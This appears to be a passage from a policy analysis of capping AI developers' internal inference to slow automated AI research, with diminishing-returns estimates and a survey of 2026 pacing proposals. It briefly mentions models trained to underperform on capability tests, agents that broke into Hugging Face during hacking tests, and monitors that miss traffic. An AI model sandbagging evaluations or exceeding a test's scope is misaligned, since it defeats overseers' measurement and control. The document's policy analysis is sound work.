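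Both quantities are shares of their level before the cap. If λ were 1, a tenth of the labour would give a tenth of the speed. With λ = 0.4, it gives about 40% of the speed (0.1^0.4). In Whitfill and Wu's formula, λ applied to all research effort; here it applies only to AI labour. With the same λ, Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour would give a 15-fold speedup. A cap that removed 90% of that labour would still leave research about six times as fast as before the copies were added.

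The value 0.4 is illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured λ directly. The closest published figure is Redwood Research's guess of 0.55 for all research labour, with 0.3 and 0.7 also plausible.

| λ | Speed left by a cap at 50% | Speed left by a cap at 10% | Cap needed to halve research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 40% | 18% |
| 0.55 | 68% | 28% | 28% |
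| 0.7 | 62% | 20% | 37% |

Some researchers use a much lower value of λ. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes, partly for simplicity, that computing power, rather than research labour, is the bottleneck. In that case λ would be 0, and a cap might even speed up research by freeing chips for experiments.

The true λ may also change as the cap tightens. In one of their two estimates, Whitfill and Wu found that labour can't replace large experiments. Suppose a company's chips allow 100 experiments a day and its agents could prepare 500. A cap at 20% would change nothing, because the agents could still prepare 100. At 10% they could prepare only 50, and research would run at half speed.

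The formula also fails for tight caps, because people keep working even when the agents are capped. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Without any AI, progress would fall to a little over half its present pace, so a 10% cap could not reduce it to 40% today. The 40% figure fits a later stage, when AI does nearly all the research.

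### How a fixed cap wears out

If the same work needs only a third of the computing power a year later, a cap at 10% will then allow 30% of the original work. With λ = 0.4, research speed rises from 40% to 62% of its original level.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms become roughly three times more efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. At the tenfold rate, a cap at 10% would allow all of the original work after one year. Both figures describe the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, so they are only a rough guide to the computing power needed to run one.

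To keep the amount of work constant, the cap has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If g is the yearly gain:

cap after t years = starting cap / gᵗ

With a threefold gain, a regulator would have to cut the cap by about 9% a month, from 10% to 3.3% over the year. With a tenfold gain, the monthly cut would be about 17%, and the cap would end the year at 1%. A law could set such a schedule in advance, but if the schedule assumed a threefold gain and the true gain was tenfold, research would be back at 64% of its original speed within a year.

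A cap on every developer would wear out more slowly, because efficiency gains come partly from the research that it slows. Suppose efficiency would triple in a year at full speed, and the gains come only from capped research. If s is research speed, starting at 0.4, then:

1/s after one year = 1/0.4 − 0.4 × ln 3 ≈ 2.06

Speed would then be about 49% instead of 62%. Capping a single developer would not produce this additional slowdown, since that developer could adopt methods its competitors publish.

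A cap set as a share of the fleet loosens whenever the developer installs more chips. If the fleet doubled and efficiency tripled, a 10% share would allow 60% of the original work and 82% of the original speed.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government measure models' capabilities and adjust the limits accordingly. Companies could respond by training models to underperform on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks and having AI systems review the companies' research records.

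### What the 2026 proposals would limit

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development". Fortune (2026) describes this wording as careful and slightly vague. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reads the request as preparation for future coordination. Automated AI development depends on internal inference, but the request does not include a limit on it.

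AI Futures Project made the most detailed proposal soon afterwards. Companies would have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to inference for outside customers and 25% to safety research, and publish the results and most of the code from that research. That would leave 5% for improving capabilities, including training, experiments and internal agents. The project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of computing power to them would.

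This would be a drastic change for Anthropic, whose customers and free users together accounted for at most 34% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026. The λ formula would understate the slowdown, because the rule cuts experiments and training along with agents. But without the safety requirement, the 70% minimum is a loose cap on internal inference, because a developer that gave up training could spend the whole remaining 30% on its own agents.

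The minimum also has a loophole. An outside company could buy access to the model, use it to generate training data or RL attempts, and sell them back to the developer, which would count the work as customer inference. AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

Its alternative is to let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This doesn't limit the amount of inference, but it prevents companies from using their newest model to develop its successor. It also slows research most when models are improving fastest, since a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind the newest one.

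The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests waiting for evidence. Regulators would identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff to customer services, new applications or safety work. This could reduce internal inference, but the proposal includes no figure for a cap.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step includes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", but Amodei does not say how much internal inference a company could use. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according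 to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, which would not limit internal use.

Amodei made a more specific proposal on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that the only exceptions would be narrow ones for safety and alignment tests. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which exempts safety work.

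At the current pace, a 14-day wait for each new model would make little difference. Suppose Anthropic switches to a new model every 120 days, and research with the previous model is 79% as fast as with the new one, as the rough comparison based on Kwa's data suggests. A 14-day wait would then reduce average research speed by about 2.5%, and a 90-day wait by about 16%. The effect would be much greater if models could build their successors in two weeks, because a 90-day wait would stretch each cycle from 14 days to 104.

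Proposals to verify international limits on AI have mostly focused on training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines an agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to declare those above 10²². Neither threshold limits how much a company can run a finished model, nor do the verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe.

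| Proposal | What it limits | Internal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | Not named |
| AI Futures Project, customer minimum | All computing not used for customers | Covered, together with training and experiments |
| AI Futures Project, age rule | AI research with models less than about nine months old | Covered by model and purpose, not by amount |
| Institute for Progress | Automated research above a risk threshold | Covered if it is part of that research; no figure |
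| Amodei, September | The rate of "unchecked AI progress" | No stated limit |
| Amodei, November | Use of a new model to improve future ones, for 60 to 90 days | Covered for that purpose and period |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Large training runs | Not covered by the training thresholds |

The AI Kill Switch Act's provisions on slowing inference come closest to a legal power to order a cap, but the bill does not specify a numerical limit.

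### Choosing between a cap and a halt

A cap is a poor response to a fault in a particular model. Suppose each instance has an independent one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a serious incident. With 46,000 instances running, the chance of at least one incident in 90 days is about 98%. A cap of 10% would leave 4,600 running, and the chance would still be about 34%. The cap would reduce the risk even less if the same fault makes every instance misbehave, or if staff keep the agents with the widest access. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running hacking tests, which would easily fit within a 10% cap.

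A cap is much better suited to concerns about the pace of AI development, because it gives people more time to study each model before the next one arrives. A regulator can also tighten it in steps. Lowering use from 100% to 50% and then to 10% would show which services depend on agents while the developer still had the capacity to restore them. Monitoring would need a separate allowance, as it would in a halt. If it counted towards the cap, each monitor would take capacity from a research agent, and the developer would have a reason to monitor less.

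A cap is harder to check than a full halt in one respect, because an auditor has to measure total use and the developer can dispute the measurement. If a meter missed a quarter of the traffic, as OpenAI's monitoring may have done, recorded use of 10% would mean true use of about 13%. Because of diminishing returns, the extra use would raise research speed only from 40% to 45%. A large evasion would matter much more, and AI Futures Project would rely on auditors with extensive access, whistleblowers and harsh penalties to find it.

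Developers are more likely to accept a cap because they can sell the computing power it frees. The Institute for Progress adds that moving chips to customers could spread the benefits of existing AI more widely. Amodei supports pacing but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Governments may resist even the milder measure. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

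Competition is also the main argument against a cap in one country. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company can risk slowing down alone, and a government may think the same about rival countries. AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies get much of their progress by distilling American models and using American algorithms. It estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if US development halted, which would leave time for a temporary cap. That estimate is uncertain, and the reply is weaker if Chinese companies can make the same progress on their own.

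A cap may also slow the safety research that is supposed to use the extra time. Exempting that research would help, but companies might relabel ordinary research as safety research, as they might with an exemption from a halt. AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish exempted work, so that competitors would also get any capability gains. Companies might then keep their best code out of safety experiments, making the results less relevant to their real systems. The project suggests starting with a 5% allocation and adjusting the publication rules before raising it.

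Critics who want a stronger measure object that slower progress can still lead to a system nobody can control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. AI Futures Project accepts part of this criticism. A cap set at a constant share of computing power gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the time is less useful. The project would eventually prefer a limit on risk, such as a 1% monthly chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future). But outside assessors would have to estimate that chance, and a government could more easily abuse their judgement than a count of chip-hours.

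In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, since Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores the rules can put the public at risk. Anthropic's own waiting period illustrates the problem with self-regulation, since it is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends that the law require.
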